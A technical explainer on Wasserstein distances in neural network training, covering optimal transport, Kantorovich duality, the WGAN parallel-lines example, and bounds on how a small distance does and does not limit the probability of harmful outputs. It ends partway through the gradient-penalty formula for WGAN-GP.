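# Wasserstein distances in neural network training: what they guarantee about outputs and what they do not

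## What the Wasserstein distance measures

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one distribution is a heap of earth and the other is the shape the heap ought to have, the distance is the least average effort needed to move the earth into that shape, where the effort of carrying a unit of earth between any two places is fixed in advance. Statisticians use it to describe how quickly a sample comes to resemble its population as the sample grows. Machine learning researchers use it to train neural networks with random outputs, such as image generators, and to prove statements about what those networks produce.

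The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, using the example of moving sand into a ditch. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich gave the problem its modern form in 1942. The distance is named after Leonid Vaserstein, who worked on it later but did not invent it. In *Statistical Optimal Transport*, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) repeat another mathematician's verdict that the name is "very questionable", and add that it has stuck.

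### Distributions, ground costs and couplings

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce some measure of error, called the loss. One kind of network, a generator, turns random noise z into an output g(z), such as an image. Because its input is random, the generator defines a probability distribution over outputs, which shifts as training changes the parameters. Training tries to match this distribution to a target distribution, usually the one the data came from. Developers don't know the data distribution, so they work with the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each of n samples from it.

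To compare two distributions of outputs, we must first choose how to measure the distance between two single outputs. This measure is called the ground cost, written d(x, y) for outputs x and y. For points in space, it is typically the straight-line distance. For documents, it can be the distance between word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words, so that replacing a word with a near synonym adds little distance. Peyré (2025) uses this example among others in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, and warns with each definition of the distance that its value depends on the ground cost chosen. Two distributions of images may be close under one ground cost and far apart under another.

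Monge looked for a map, a rule that sends all the probability at each point x to a single destination. Such a map does not always exist. In an example from Chewi and colleagues, all the probability starts at 0, and the target has half at −1 and half at 1. No map can produce this target, because a map must send everything at 0 to the same place. Kantorovich allowed the probability at a point to be split. His plans are couplings, which are joint distributions over pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows the first distribution and y on its own follows the second. If both distributions have finitely many points, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers whose rows sum to the first distribution's probabilities and whose columns sum to the second's. At least one coupling always exists, since x and y can be independent.

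The two Wasserstein distances that matter most for neural networks are then:

- W1(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings of P and Q, of the average of d(x, y);
- W2(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings of P and Q, of the square root of the average of d(x, y)².

W2 is never smaller than W1, because squaring gives long moves more weight. If the averages are finite, both are metrics: they are symmetric, are zero only when the two distributions are the same, and satisfy the triangle inequality.

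### An example by hand

Suppose a generator outputs the number 1 half of the time and the number 3 the other half, while the target has half of its probability at 0 and half at 5. The ground cost is the ordinary difference between two numbers. Let a be the probability that a plan moves from 1 to 0. The row and column totals fix the rest: ½ − a goes from 1 to 5, another ½ − a goes from 3 to 0, and a goes from 3 to 5. The average distance is

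a·1 + (½ − a)·4 + (½ − a)·3 + a·2 = 3.5 − 4a.

This is smallest when a takes its largest possible value, ½. The best plan therefore sends the 1s to 0 and the 3s to 5, which gives W1 = 1.5. The same plan minimizes the average squared distance, which is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so W2 = √2.5 ≈ 1.58.

| Plan | a | Average distance | Root of the average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0, 3 to 5 | ½ | 1.5 | 1.58 |
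| Independent pairing | ¼ | 2.5 | 2.74 |
| 1 to 5, 3 to 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.54 |

On a line, matching values in order, low with low and high with high, is always optimal. Images and texts have no such order, so computing the distance between two sets of n equally weighted samples requires searching for the optimal one-to-one matching between them.

### The dual form of W1

W1 has a second formula, in which nothing moves. A function f is L-Lipschitz if f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than L times d(x, y); a 1-Lipschitz function, in other words, changes no faster than the ground cost. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that

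W1(P, Q) = the maximum, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, of (the average of f under P) − (the average of f under Q).

The order of P and Q makes no difference, since −f is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. In the example, the function f(x) = x averages 2 over the generator's outputs and 2.5 over the target, a gap of 0.5. The function f(x) = |x − 2| averages 1 over the generator's outputs and 2.5 over the target, a larger gap of 1.5, which equals the cost of the best plan.

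Half of this agreement is easy to prove. For any coupling and any 1-Lipschitz function f, the gap between the two averages of f is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the pairs in the coupling. Each of those differences is at most d(x, y), so the gap is at most the coupling's average distance. If the gap for some function equals the average distance for some coupling, both are optimal. In the example, |x − 2| gives a gap of 1.5, so no coupling can have an average distance below 1.5.

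It is harder to show that a matching function always exists, but an economic interpretation helps. Let f be the price of coal at each place and d the cost of freight between places. The Lipschitz condition means that prices in two places never differ by more than the freight between them, so no merchant can profit by buying in one and selling in the other. For a cheapest shipping plan, there are prices that meet this condition and differ by exactly the freight between the two ends of every route used. If no such prices existed, rerouting some of the coal would save money. The total price difference over all the coal shipped therefore equals the total freight bill.

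Chewi and colleagues derive the same result from a more general dual with two functions, f and g, constrained so that f(x) + g(y) ≤ d(x, y). For a given f, the best g is the largest the constraint permits, and this g is always 1-Lipschitz. The best f for that g is then −g, so the dual needs only one function.

By the dual, W1 is at most ε exactly when the averages of every 1-Lipschitz function under the two distributions agree to within ε. Working out what this implies for a single event, such as a harmful output, takes further argument. The dual also explains how a neural network can estimate W1, which it does by searching for the function f.

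### Three measures that ignore distance

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. It is itself a transport cost, for a ground cost that charges 1 for every move, however short, and 0 for staying put. (Peyré leaves out a factor of one half, so that the maximum there is 2.)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under P of log(P(x)/Q(x)), with densities in place of probabilities for continuous outputs. Swapping P and Q can change its value, and it is infinite if something has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Much of classical model fitting chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, which, with enough data, amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the target to the model.

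The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their even mixture M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q is symmetric and always finite, and it reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), when P and Q have no outcome in common.

The generator and the target in the worked example have no points in common, so their total variation distance is 1, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, and their KL divergence is infinite in both directions. If the target's points move to 1.01 and 3.01, W1 drops from 1.5 to 0.01, but the other three do not change.

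Something similar happens between a continuous distribution and its own samples. For example, we can compare the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with n equally weighted points at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The total variation is 1 for every n, because the points have all of the probability under one distribution and none under the other. W1 is 1/(2n), because the probability in each stretch of length 1/n moves to the right-hand end, an average distance of 1/(2n). This matters because developers fit generators to samples.

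### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the best-known example of why this could matter for training. The target distribution is uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane, consisting of the points (0, z) with z between 0 and 1. The generator has one parameter, θ, and maps z, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], to the point (θ, z). Its outputs lie on a parallel segment at distance |θ| from the target, so training should bring θ to 0.

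Moving every point straight across costs |θ|, so W1 is at most |θ|. The function that returns a point's horizontal coordinate is 1-Lipschitz, and its two averages differ by |θ|, so W1 is at least |θ|. Hence W1 = |θ|. For every θ other than 0 the two segments have no point in common, which puts the total variation at 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence at log 2 and both KL divergences at infinity. All three drop to 0 only when θ is exactly 0. (The formula for the Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Wasserstein GAN* omits the two halves, but the value log 2 needs them.)

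Networks learn by gradient descent, which moves the parameters at each step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. W1 equals |θ|, whose slope is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so every step under W1 pushes the generator towards the target from any distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is flat except for a jump at θ = 0. Its gradient is therefore zero however close or far apart the segments are, and gradient descent does not move the generator.

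Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that W1 is continuous in the generator's parameters whenever the generator's output is. For ordinary feedforward networks whose input noise has finite average size, W1 is also differentiable almost everywhere. Neither result holds for the Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences. Let f be the 1-Lipschitz function that attains the maximum in the dual, so that its average is higher over the target than over the generator's outputs. They show that the gradient of W1 with respect to the parameters is minus the average gradient of f(g(z)). A descent step therefore moves the generated points towards higher values of f. For the parallel segments with θ above zero, f is minus the horizontal coordinate, so the points move left, towards the target.

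A usable gradient does not guarantee that training reaches the lowest loss, because it only describes the loss near the current parameters. The loss is not convex in a real network's parameters, so it can have local minima that are not global. The formula also assumes the exact optimal f, which a trained network only approximates.

### How far the example carries over to real training

The example was a criticism of generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability D(x) that x is real. The discriminator maximises the average of log D over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated ones. With the best possible discriminator, this sum equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2, so a generator that minimises the sum also minimises that divergence.

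Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argue in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that real training resembles the parallel lines. A generator whose noise has fewer dimensions than its outputs can reach only a thin sheet within the space of all outputs, and there is good evidence that natural data also lie close to such sheets. Two thin sheets in general position overlap in a negligible part of each, if at all. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then exactly log 2 and the KL divergences are infinite, however close the sheets lie. To check the claim on images, they trained a standard convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero each time, even after 25 passes, when the images already looked good.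 In some cases it reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

A perfect discriminator gives the generator no gradient to learn from, because it is flat around the generated samples. Arjovsky and Bottou show that if the discriminator is within ε of a perfect one, the gradient that reaches the generator is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its parameters. This bound shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches a perfect one.

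That bound applies to a generator that minimises log(1 − D). The original GAN paper had already recommended a different loss, −log D, which most implementations adopted. Its gradient is the slope of D divided by D, which can be sizeable even when both are tiny. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested the parallel-lines thought experiment with this loss. They placed the data on a random line in a higher-dimensional space, gave the generator its own line, and trained for 200,000 steps with five discriminator updates per step. The generator found the data, although minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence itself would have failed. The fit was weaker in higher dimensions, and 100 discriminator updates per step gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10. Arjovsky and Bottou had also found that updates under −log D become unstable as the discriminator improves. The parallel-lines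 example therefore shows which of these distances has a useful slope, but it does not imply that a GAN without a Wasserstein distance will fail, because a GAN in practice does not descend the Jensen–Shannon divergence step by step.

The contrast also depends on outputs being able to come arbitrarily close to one another. Suppose the possible outputs form a finite list, where the smallest distance between two different outputs is d_min and the largest is d_max. Peyré shows that W1 is at least d_min times the total variation (scaled from 0 to 1) and at most d_max times it, so if either W1 or the total variation goes to zero, the other does too. Texts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary form such a list, so they have no equivalent of the jump at θ = 0, although W1 still counts a near miss as a smaller error than a distant one.

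### Four uses of the distance

Neural network training can use a Wasserstein distance in four places, and a guarantee that holds in one does not apply to the others.

The Wasserstein distance can be used as a loss. Training then adjusts a generator to reduce W1 or W2 between its outputs and the target. The exact distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same, but training has to estimate it at every step from samples alone.

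The Wasserstein distance can serve as a penalty, added to the loss of a network trained for some other goal, for moving away from a reference distribution. How far the network moves depends on the penalty's weight as well as on the distance. Peyré describes a related penalty, the Monge gap, which is the difference between the average transport cost of the network's map and the lowest cost of producing the same distribution of outputs. A network can reduce this gap to zero while its outputs are far from any target, so a transport term in a loss does not by itself mean that training matches a distribution.

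A proved bound can limit the Wasserstein distance even though training never computes it. Suppose a developer reduces a KL divergence to κ during training. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to √(κ/2). If all outputs lie in a ball of diameter D, a theorem in Chewi and colleagues limits W1 to D times the total variation. The two results together give W1 ≤ D√(κ/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 guarantees a W1 of at most a tenth of the diameter. The guarantee depends on evidence that the KL divergence really is that small.

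The Wasserstein distance can also serve as a radius. All distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the empirical distribution form a Wasserstein ball, and training can minimise the worst average loss over this ball instead of the average loss on the samples. The distributions in the ball are usually distributions of data, including inputs the model may receive after training, and the model's outputs enter only through the loss. The radius is in the units of the ground cost, so choosing it means deciding how far the data may shift and how to measure that shift.

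## What a small distance implies about outputs

Suppose a developer knows that the exact W1 between a network's output distribution P and the target distribution Q is small. (Estimating it from samples introduces error.) The average of any smooth score is then nearly the same under P as under Q, but the probability of a harmful output may still differ substantially. A small distance between the two sets of outputs does not show that the network answers any particular prompt correctly, either.

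### Averages of smooth scores

Let f be a score for single outputs, such as a toxicity rating. If f is L-Lipschitz, its averages under P and Q differ by at most L·W1(P, Q). This follows from the dual form of W1, because f/L is 1-Lipschitz. No smaller bound holds for every L-Lipschitz score. If W1 is 0.001 and the toxicity rating has L = 5, the average toxicity of the network's outputs is within 0.005 of the target's.

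The bound weakens as L grows, and L depends on the ground cost. If the score is itself a neural network, a tiny change to an image may change its rating a lot, so L may be large. Some useful scores have no finite L. One is x², whose slope grows without limit. If the target has all its probability at 0, and a model outputs 1,000 once in a million times and 0 otherwise, W1 is 0.001, yet the average of x² is 0 for the target and 1 for the model. W2 is 1, a thousand times larger than W1. Chewi and colleagues prove that if two distributions have sufficiently light tails and are close in a Wasserstein distance of any order above 1, all their moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) are close too.

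A score that equals 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest is not Lipschitz either when outputs can vary continuously, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the harmful region. Its average is the probability of a harmful output, which is often what a developer most wants to bound.

### The margin bound

W1 alone does not limit the difference between P(A) and Q(A), the probabilities of an event A. Gibbs and Su (2002) show this with point masses in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. Let Q have all its probability at 0 and P have all of it at 1/n. Then W1 is 1/n, but the event "the output is greater than 0" has probability 0 under Q and 1 under P, however large n is.

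A bound becomes possible if we also count the outputs near A. Let A_r be the set of outputs closer than r to some point of A. Draw a pair (x, y) from the best coupling, with x from P and y from Q. If x lies in A, then either y is closer than r to x, so that y lies in A_r, or the distance between them is at least r. Therefore

P(A) ≤ Q(A_r) + Prob(d(x, y) ≥ r).

Markov's inequality limits the last term. It states that a non-negative quantity with average m reaches r or more with probability at most m/r. The average of d(x, y) is W1, so

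P(A) ≤ Q(A_r) + W1(P, Q)/r for every r > 0.

This is the margin bound. Gibbs and Su use the same argument to compare W1 with the Prokhorov distance, which is the smallest ε such that P(A) ≤ Q(A_ε) + ε for every event A. Setting r = √W1 shows that the Prokhorov distance is at most √W1. A W1 of 0.001 therefore guarantees only that the Prokhorov distance is at most 0.032, which is a much weaker statement about events than a reader might expect from a W1 that small.

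To see why the margin matters, suppose outputs are numbers, every output of 0.1 or more is harmful, and the target has all its probability at 0. One model puts 1% of its outputs at 0.1 and the rest at 0. Another puts all of its outputs at 0.001. Both models are at Wasserstein-1 distance 0.001 from the target, but only the first produces harmful outputs.

| | 1% of outputs at 0.1 | All outputs at 0.001 |
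|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1% | 0 |
| W1 from the target | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| W2 from the target | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 |
| KL(target, model) | 0.01 | infinite |
| KL(model, target) | infinite | infinite |

W1 multiplies the share of outputs that move by how far they move, so it is the same for both models. Total variation is far larger for the harmless model. With r = 0.1, the margin bound limits the share of harmful outputs to 0 + 0.001/0.1 = 1%, which is exactly the harmful model's share. If harm began at 0.01 instead, the same W1 would allow up to 10% harmful outputs, and if it began at 0.001, all of them could be harmful. To guarantee less than one harmful output in a million at a margin of 0.1, the developer would need a W1 below one ten-millionth.

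### The exact worst case

The margin bound can be loose, and Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derive the exact answer. They ask for the largest probability that any distribution within transport cost δ of Q can give to a closed set A. For W1, with d(y, A) as the distance from y to the nearest point of A, their answer is the minimum over r of

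δ/r + the average under Q of max(0, 1 − d(y, A)/r).

The function being averaged is a ramp that equals 1 on A and falls to 0 at distance r from A. Its slope is 1/r, so the formula is the Lipschitz bound applied to a smoothed version of the event. The ramp is at most 1 and is zero outside A_r, so replacing it with 1 on all of A_r recovers the margin bound.

Blanchet and Murthy also describe the distribution that attains the maximum. It is Q with the outputs nearest to A moved just over the edge until the transport budget is used up, and everything else left in place. In the usual continuous case, the worst-case probability of A therefore equals the probability under Q of an enlarged version of A. Suppose that Q is uniform between 0 and 1 and that outputs of 1 or more are harmful, so the probability of harm under Q is zero. Moving everything within u of the edge uses u²/2 of the budget. With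 a budget of 0.001, u is about 0.045, so up to 4.5% of the outputs can become harmful. The margin bound at its best r gives 6.3%.

The effect is greatest for rare events. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, study all distributions within a W2 distance of δ of a standard normal distribution. The rare event is an output landing in a convex region whose nearest point is r standard deviations from the centre. Under the normal distribution, its probability falls roughly like exp(−r²/2). They prove that the worst-case probability falls no faster than about δ²/r² when r is large. For example, suppose the region is everything above r on a line. Moving a fraction δ²/r² of the outputs to r from between the centre and r gives an average squared distance of at most δ², which the W2 limit permits.

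For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 5 with a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Within a W2 distance of 0.1, moving the nearest outputs first can raise this to about 0.27%, or 1 in 370. A model's samples could look almost the same as the target's even if the model produced the rare event thousands of times more often.

Heavy-tailed targets have a similar problem. A distribution has tail index β if the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like 1/x^β. According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021), the worst-case tail index in a Wasserstein ball around such a distribution equals the order p of the distance, provided that p is below β. If the target's tail falls like 1/x⁵, the worst-case probability falls only like 1/x within a W1 ball and like 1/x² within a W2 ball. A trained network need not be close to these worst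 cases, but a small distance does not rule them out. To exclude them, a developer needs other evidence, such as tests aimed at the rare event itself.

### Higher orders and the largest move

W2 gives a stronger margin bound than W1 when the margin is large compared with the distance. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance replaces W1/r with (W2/r)², so a W2 of 0.001 and a margin of 0.1 allow at most 0.01% harmful outputs if the target has none within the margin. For a Wasserstein distance of order p, which averages the p-th power of the distance and then takes the p-th root, the term is (W_p/r)^p. *Finite-Sample Wasserstein Error Bounds and Concentration Inequalities for Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (2026) uses this step for algorithms that improve an estimate from noisy data. In one version of the argument, multiplying the Wasserstein bound by (2/δ)^(1/p) gives a statement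 that holds with probability 1 − δ. At δ = one in a million, the factor is 2 million for p = 1 and about 11 for p = 6, but W_p itself grows with p, which reduces the gain.

The limit of this sequence is W∞, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines using the longest move in a coupling instead of the average one, ignoring moves with probability zero. W∞ is the smallest such longest move over all couplings, and it is at least as large as every W_p. If W∞ is below r, some coupling moves every output by less than r, so P(A) ≤ Q(A_r) with no added term. The converse also holds, because W∞ is the smallest ε for which P(A) ≤ Q(A_ε) for every event A, a theorem of Strassen that *Irregularity of distribution in Wasserstein distance* (2019) notes.

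If W∞ were below the margin, the model would therefore have zero probability of producing an output in a harmful region that the target avoids. This guarantee is hard to get because even very rare outputs can determine W∞. In the table's harmful model, W∞ is 0.1, the full distance to the harmful region, and it would still be 0.1 if the model moved only one output in a billion there.

A compromise is to let a small fraction of the outputs move anywhere and limit how far the rest can move. The Lévy–Prokhorov set does this. It contains every distribution that can be coupled to Q so that at most a fraction ρ of the pairs are more than ε apart. By Markov's inequality, every distribution within a W1 distance of δ from Q belongs to the set with ε = r and ρ = δ/r, for any r > 0. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, applies the idea to conformal prediction, which uses past error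 scores to set a threshold that a new score should stay below with a chosen probability. To keep 90% coverage when the scores may shift with ρ = 0.02, the method takes the 92% quantile of the past scores instead of the 90% quantile, to allow for the 2% that may move anywhere, and then adds ε to allow for the small moves of the rest.

### What total variation and KL add

Total variation needs no margin. If it is at most ε, then P(A) is at most Q(A) + ε for every event A, even when the target's outputs lie close to the boundary of A. But total variation counts a small, harmless shift in an output as much as a large one. On a finite list of outputs, W1 also limits the change in every event's probability, because total variation is at most W1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest distance between two different outputs. This is the margin bound with r = d_min, since every output outside A is at least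 d_min from A. If the closest two texts are 0.01 apart, a W1 of 0.001 limits the change in any event's probability to 10 percentage points.

A model close to the target in either distance can still give positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the target. If the model is within a total variation of ε, that probability can be as high as ε. To rule this out, we need a bound on the density ratio, such as P(x) ≤ C·Q(x) for every output x. Summing over the outputs in A gives P(A) ≤ C·Q(A), so P(A) is zero whenever Q(A) is. For countable sets of outputs, the separation distance in Gibbs and Su's comparison gives such a bound. It is the largest value of 1 − Q(x)/P(x) over the outputs that P can produce. If the separation is s, then P(A) ≤ Q(A)/(1 − s) for every event A. For example, a separation of ½ means that no event is more than twice as likely under the model as under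 the target.

The KL divergence from the model to the target, KL(P, Q), lies between total variation and a density-ratio bound. If it is finite, an event that is impossible under Q is impossible under P as well. It also limits total variation through Pinsker's inequality, but it does not limit the ratio for rare events very tightly. Suppose that harm has a probability of one in a million under Q, and that KL(P, Q) is at most 0.02. Sorting the outputs into harmful and harmless cannot increase the KL divergence, so if p is the probability of harm under P and q is one in a million,

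p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.02.

The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.29%, or about 2,900 times the original rate. Pinsker's inequality alone gives a looser upper bound of 10%. A bound of 2 on the density ratio would have limited p to two in a million.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Ordinary likelihood training reduces KL(Q, P), from the target to the model. A small KL(Q, P) means that the model covers what the target produces, but the model may also produce other things. In the earlier table, the model with 1% harmful outputs has a KL(Q, P) of only 0.01, though the target never produces harmful outputs.

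If the output space has diameter D, then W1 is at most D times the total variation distance.

| What the developer knows | The average of an L-Lipschitz score changes by at most | P(A) is at most |
|---|---|---|
| W1 ≤ ε | Lε | Q(A_r) + ε/r, for any r |
| W∞ < ε | Lε | Q(A_ε) |
| Total variation ≤ ε | LDε | Q(A) + ε |
| KL(P, Q) ≤ κ | LD√(κ/2) | Q(A) + √(κ/2), and 0 if Q(A) = 0 |
| P(x) ≤ C·Q(x) for all x | LD(1 − 1/C) | C·Q(A) |

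A developer who worries about forbidden outputs would prefer the last two rows, but their strictness is also a drawback. Blanchet and Murthy chose transport costs because two distributions can have an infinite KL divergence even when they produce nearly identical samples with high probability. A KL ball around a smooth random process, for example, can leave out every discrete approximation to it.

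### Right outputs for the wrong prompts

Most networks in use respond to inputs, but all these bounds compare only the overall distributions of outputs, not the outputs for each input. Suppose a chatbot is asked equally often whether water is safe to drink and whether bleach is. The right answers are yes and no, respectively. A chatbot that swaps them gets every answer wrong, but it still answers yes half the time and no half the time, just like the target. W1, total variation and KL divergence between the two distributions of answers are therefore all zero.

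This problem is well known in image translation, where a network turns photographs of horses, for example, into photographs of zebras. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) trained networks on two collections of images with no matched pairs. They point out that infinitely many mappings produce the same distribution of outputs, and that a large enough network could map the input images to any permutation of the target images. Their method, CycleGAN, trains a second network to translate back and penalises the difference between the original image and the result. This excludes mappings that lose information, such as one that sends every horse to the same zebra, but still allows a swap, because swapping twice restores the original.

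Comparing the joint distribution of prompts and answers does rule out the swap. The target contains the pairs (water, yes) and (bleach, no), while the chatbot produces (water, no) and (bleach, yes). These distributions differ, so their W1 distance is positive. If the joint distance is exactly zero, the chatbot's answers have the right distribution for every prompt, except perhaps for a set of prompts with total probability zero. The developer needs matched pairs of prompts and answers to train this way.

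However, the joint distance can be small even when the errors are large. *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* (Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure as the swap. Let the two prompts be at distance 1 from each other and the two answers at distance n. A transport plan can correct the pairs by moving the answers a distance of n or the prompts a distance of 1. The joint W1 is therefore 1 (for n of at least 1), but the average distance between the right and wrong answers to each prompt is n. With n = 100, the joint distance is a hundredth of the error that users would experience. The questions about water and bleach differ by one word, so a ground cost for texts might well place them close together.

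Chemseddine and colleagues prove that the average per-prompt distance equals a conditional Wasserstein distance, whose transport plans may move answers but not prompts. In the dual form for W1, the scoring function must be 1-Lipschitz in the answer only, and may change abruptly from one prompt to the next. Increasing the distance between prompts has a similar effect. In the example, once that distance is at least n, the joint W1 is also n. The KL divergence does not have this problem, because when both joint distributions have the same prompt distribution, their KL divergence equals the average of the per-prompt KL divergences.

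Even the conditional distance is an average over prompts. If it is δ and a prompt has probability π, the distance between the network's answers and the right answers to that prompt can be as large as δ/π. For a prompt with probability one in a million, an average of 0.001 allows a distance of 1,000, which usually means no guarantee in a bounded output space. The average also covers only the prompts the developer used, and people looking for harmful answers will send different ones.

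### Matching a flawed target

A distance of zero means that P equals Q, so if 3% of the target's outputs are false or abusive, 3% of the model's are too. A small distance has nearly the same effect, because the margin bound also holds with P and Q exchanged. If a share q of the target's outputs is harmful and at least r away from any harmless output, the model produces harmful outputs with a probability of at least q − W1/r. For example, if q is 3%, r is 0.1 and W1 is 0.001, at least 2% of the model's outputs are harmful. Reducing W1 further raises this minimum towards 3%.

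For the same reason, a model can only improve on its target by moving away from it. If the target's average quality score is 0.70 and the score has L = 2, a model that averages 0.80 must be at least 0.05 from the target in W1. Let Q* be the distribution the developer actually wants. By the triangle inequality, W1(P, Q*) is at least W1(Q, Q*) − W1(P, Q). Once the model is much closer to the target than the target is to Q*, nearly all of the remaining error comes from the target, and more training on the same target cannot remove it.

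Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed how a mismatched target can affect individual images. They trained networks to convert synthetic brain scans from one type of MRI image (Flair) to another (T1). Half of the scans showed a tumour. They varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, and trained three kinds of network at each step. For CycleGAN, half of the Flair images were healthy at every step. They then used a separate classifier, which was right about 80% of the time, to check the translations of 300 new scans for tumours.

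The classifier found tumours more often in CycleGAN's translations when the target had more of them. The network removed tumours from sick patients' scans when the target was all healthy, and added them to healthy scans when every target image showed a tumour. CycleGAN was trained with GAN losses rather than Wasserstein distances, but the cause is the same for any loss that is lowest when the two distributions are equal. If half of the inputs show a tumour and none of the targets do, a network can reach that minimum only by removing tumours.

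Training on matched pairs helped but did not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues tested a GAN whose discriminator received each input together with its output, so that it compared joint distributions. The classifier's labels for its translations were more stable, but the pixel error still changed with the share of tumours in the training data. A network trained only to minimise the average pixel difference from the correct image showed the least bias. It also failed on tumours when its training data had none, because it had no examples of how a tumour should look in a T1 image.

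A developer can filter a harmful target and use the margin bound to decide how much to remove. If the developer deletes every example that is in the harmful region A or closer than r to it, then Q(A_r) is zero and the model's probability of harm is at most W1/r, with W1 now measured from the filtered target. Filtering works for outputs that nobody should receive whatever the prompt, but not for tumours in medical scans. When a patient has a tumour, the correct output must show it, and a network trained on a target without tumours learns to leave it out.

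## Training a critic to estimate the distance

A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside the parallel-lines example, estimates W1 through its dual form. It trains a second network, the critic, to approximate the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest gap between its average over the target and its average over the generator's outputs. The critic gives each image a score. Training raises the scores of real images and lowers those of generated ones, and the generator then learns to produce images that score higher.

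The difference between a critic's average scores on real and generated images is an estimate of W1, which a developer can watch during training. The generator's updates depend only on the critic's gradient at the generated images, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. This direction can be nearly right even when the critic's estimate of W1 is several times too high.

### The original algorithm

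Let f be the critic and g the generator. The critic's updates increase the following quantity, and the generator's updates reduce it:

(average of f(x) over real samples x) − (average of f(g(z)) over noise z).

One round of the original algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw 64 real images and 64 noise vectors, and run the noise through the generator to get 64 generated images.
2. Change the critic's weights by a small step that widens the gap between its average scores for the two sets.
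3. Clip the critic's weights, so that any weight above 0.01 becomes 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 becomes −0.01.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the critic has had five updates.
5. Draw 64 new noise vectors, and change the generator's parameters by a small step that raises the critic's average score for the generated images.

The critic keeps its weights from one round to the next, so it starts each round fitted to a slightly older generator. Arjovsky and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.00005 and the optimiser RMSProp, which scales each step according to the recent size of the gradients. Training was sometimes unstable with Adam, which also uses momentum from earlier steps. They suspected that momentum works badly here because the critic's loss changes whenever the generator does.

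Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a critic, unlike an ordinary GAN's discriminator, cannot become too good, so developers should train it as far as possible before each generator update. They call the procedure "principled under the optimality assumption", because their formula for the gradient of W1 needs the exact best function in the dual. Applying the formula to a trained critic takes three assumptions:

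- Some setting of the critic's weights must reproduce the best function, up to a constant factor. Arjovsky and colleagues call this "a pretty strong assumption".
- The critic's updates must find that setting again after every change to the generator. The original settings allow five updates, on 320 real images in total.
- Averages over 64 samples must be close to averages over the whole distributions.

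The formula does not bound the error in the gradient when the critic is only close to optimal. A critic can nearly maximize the gap and still give the generator a wrong gradient, because the gap depends on the critic's values and the generator's update depends on its slopes. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 to the critic changes the gap by at most 0.002, but it can reverse the slope at a generated image.

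### Keeping the critic Lipschitz

Without a limit on its slope, a critic could widen the gap indefinitely by multiplying all its scores by a larger number. Weight clipping makes the critic K-Lipschitz, so its gap can reach K·W1 instead of W1, but K depends on the architecture and is hard to guess. For example, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs stretches some inputs by a factor of 5.12 if all its weights are 0.01, but stretches none by more than about 0.45 if those weights have random signs. Over four such layers, these factors compound to about 690 and 0.04.

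Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", but kept it because it was simple and already performed well. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained 12-layer networks on a toy dataset with clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and each time the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also pushed the weights to the two ends of the allowed range and produced critics much simpler than the optimal one.

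Their alternative, WGAN-GP, replaces clipping with a gradient penalty. The critic now minimises

(average of f over generated images) − (average of f over real images) + λ · average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)².

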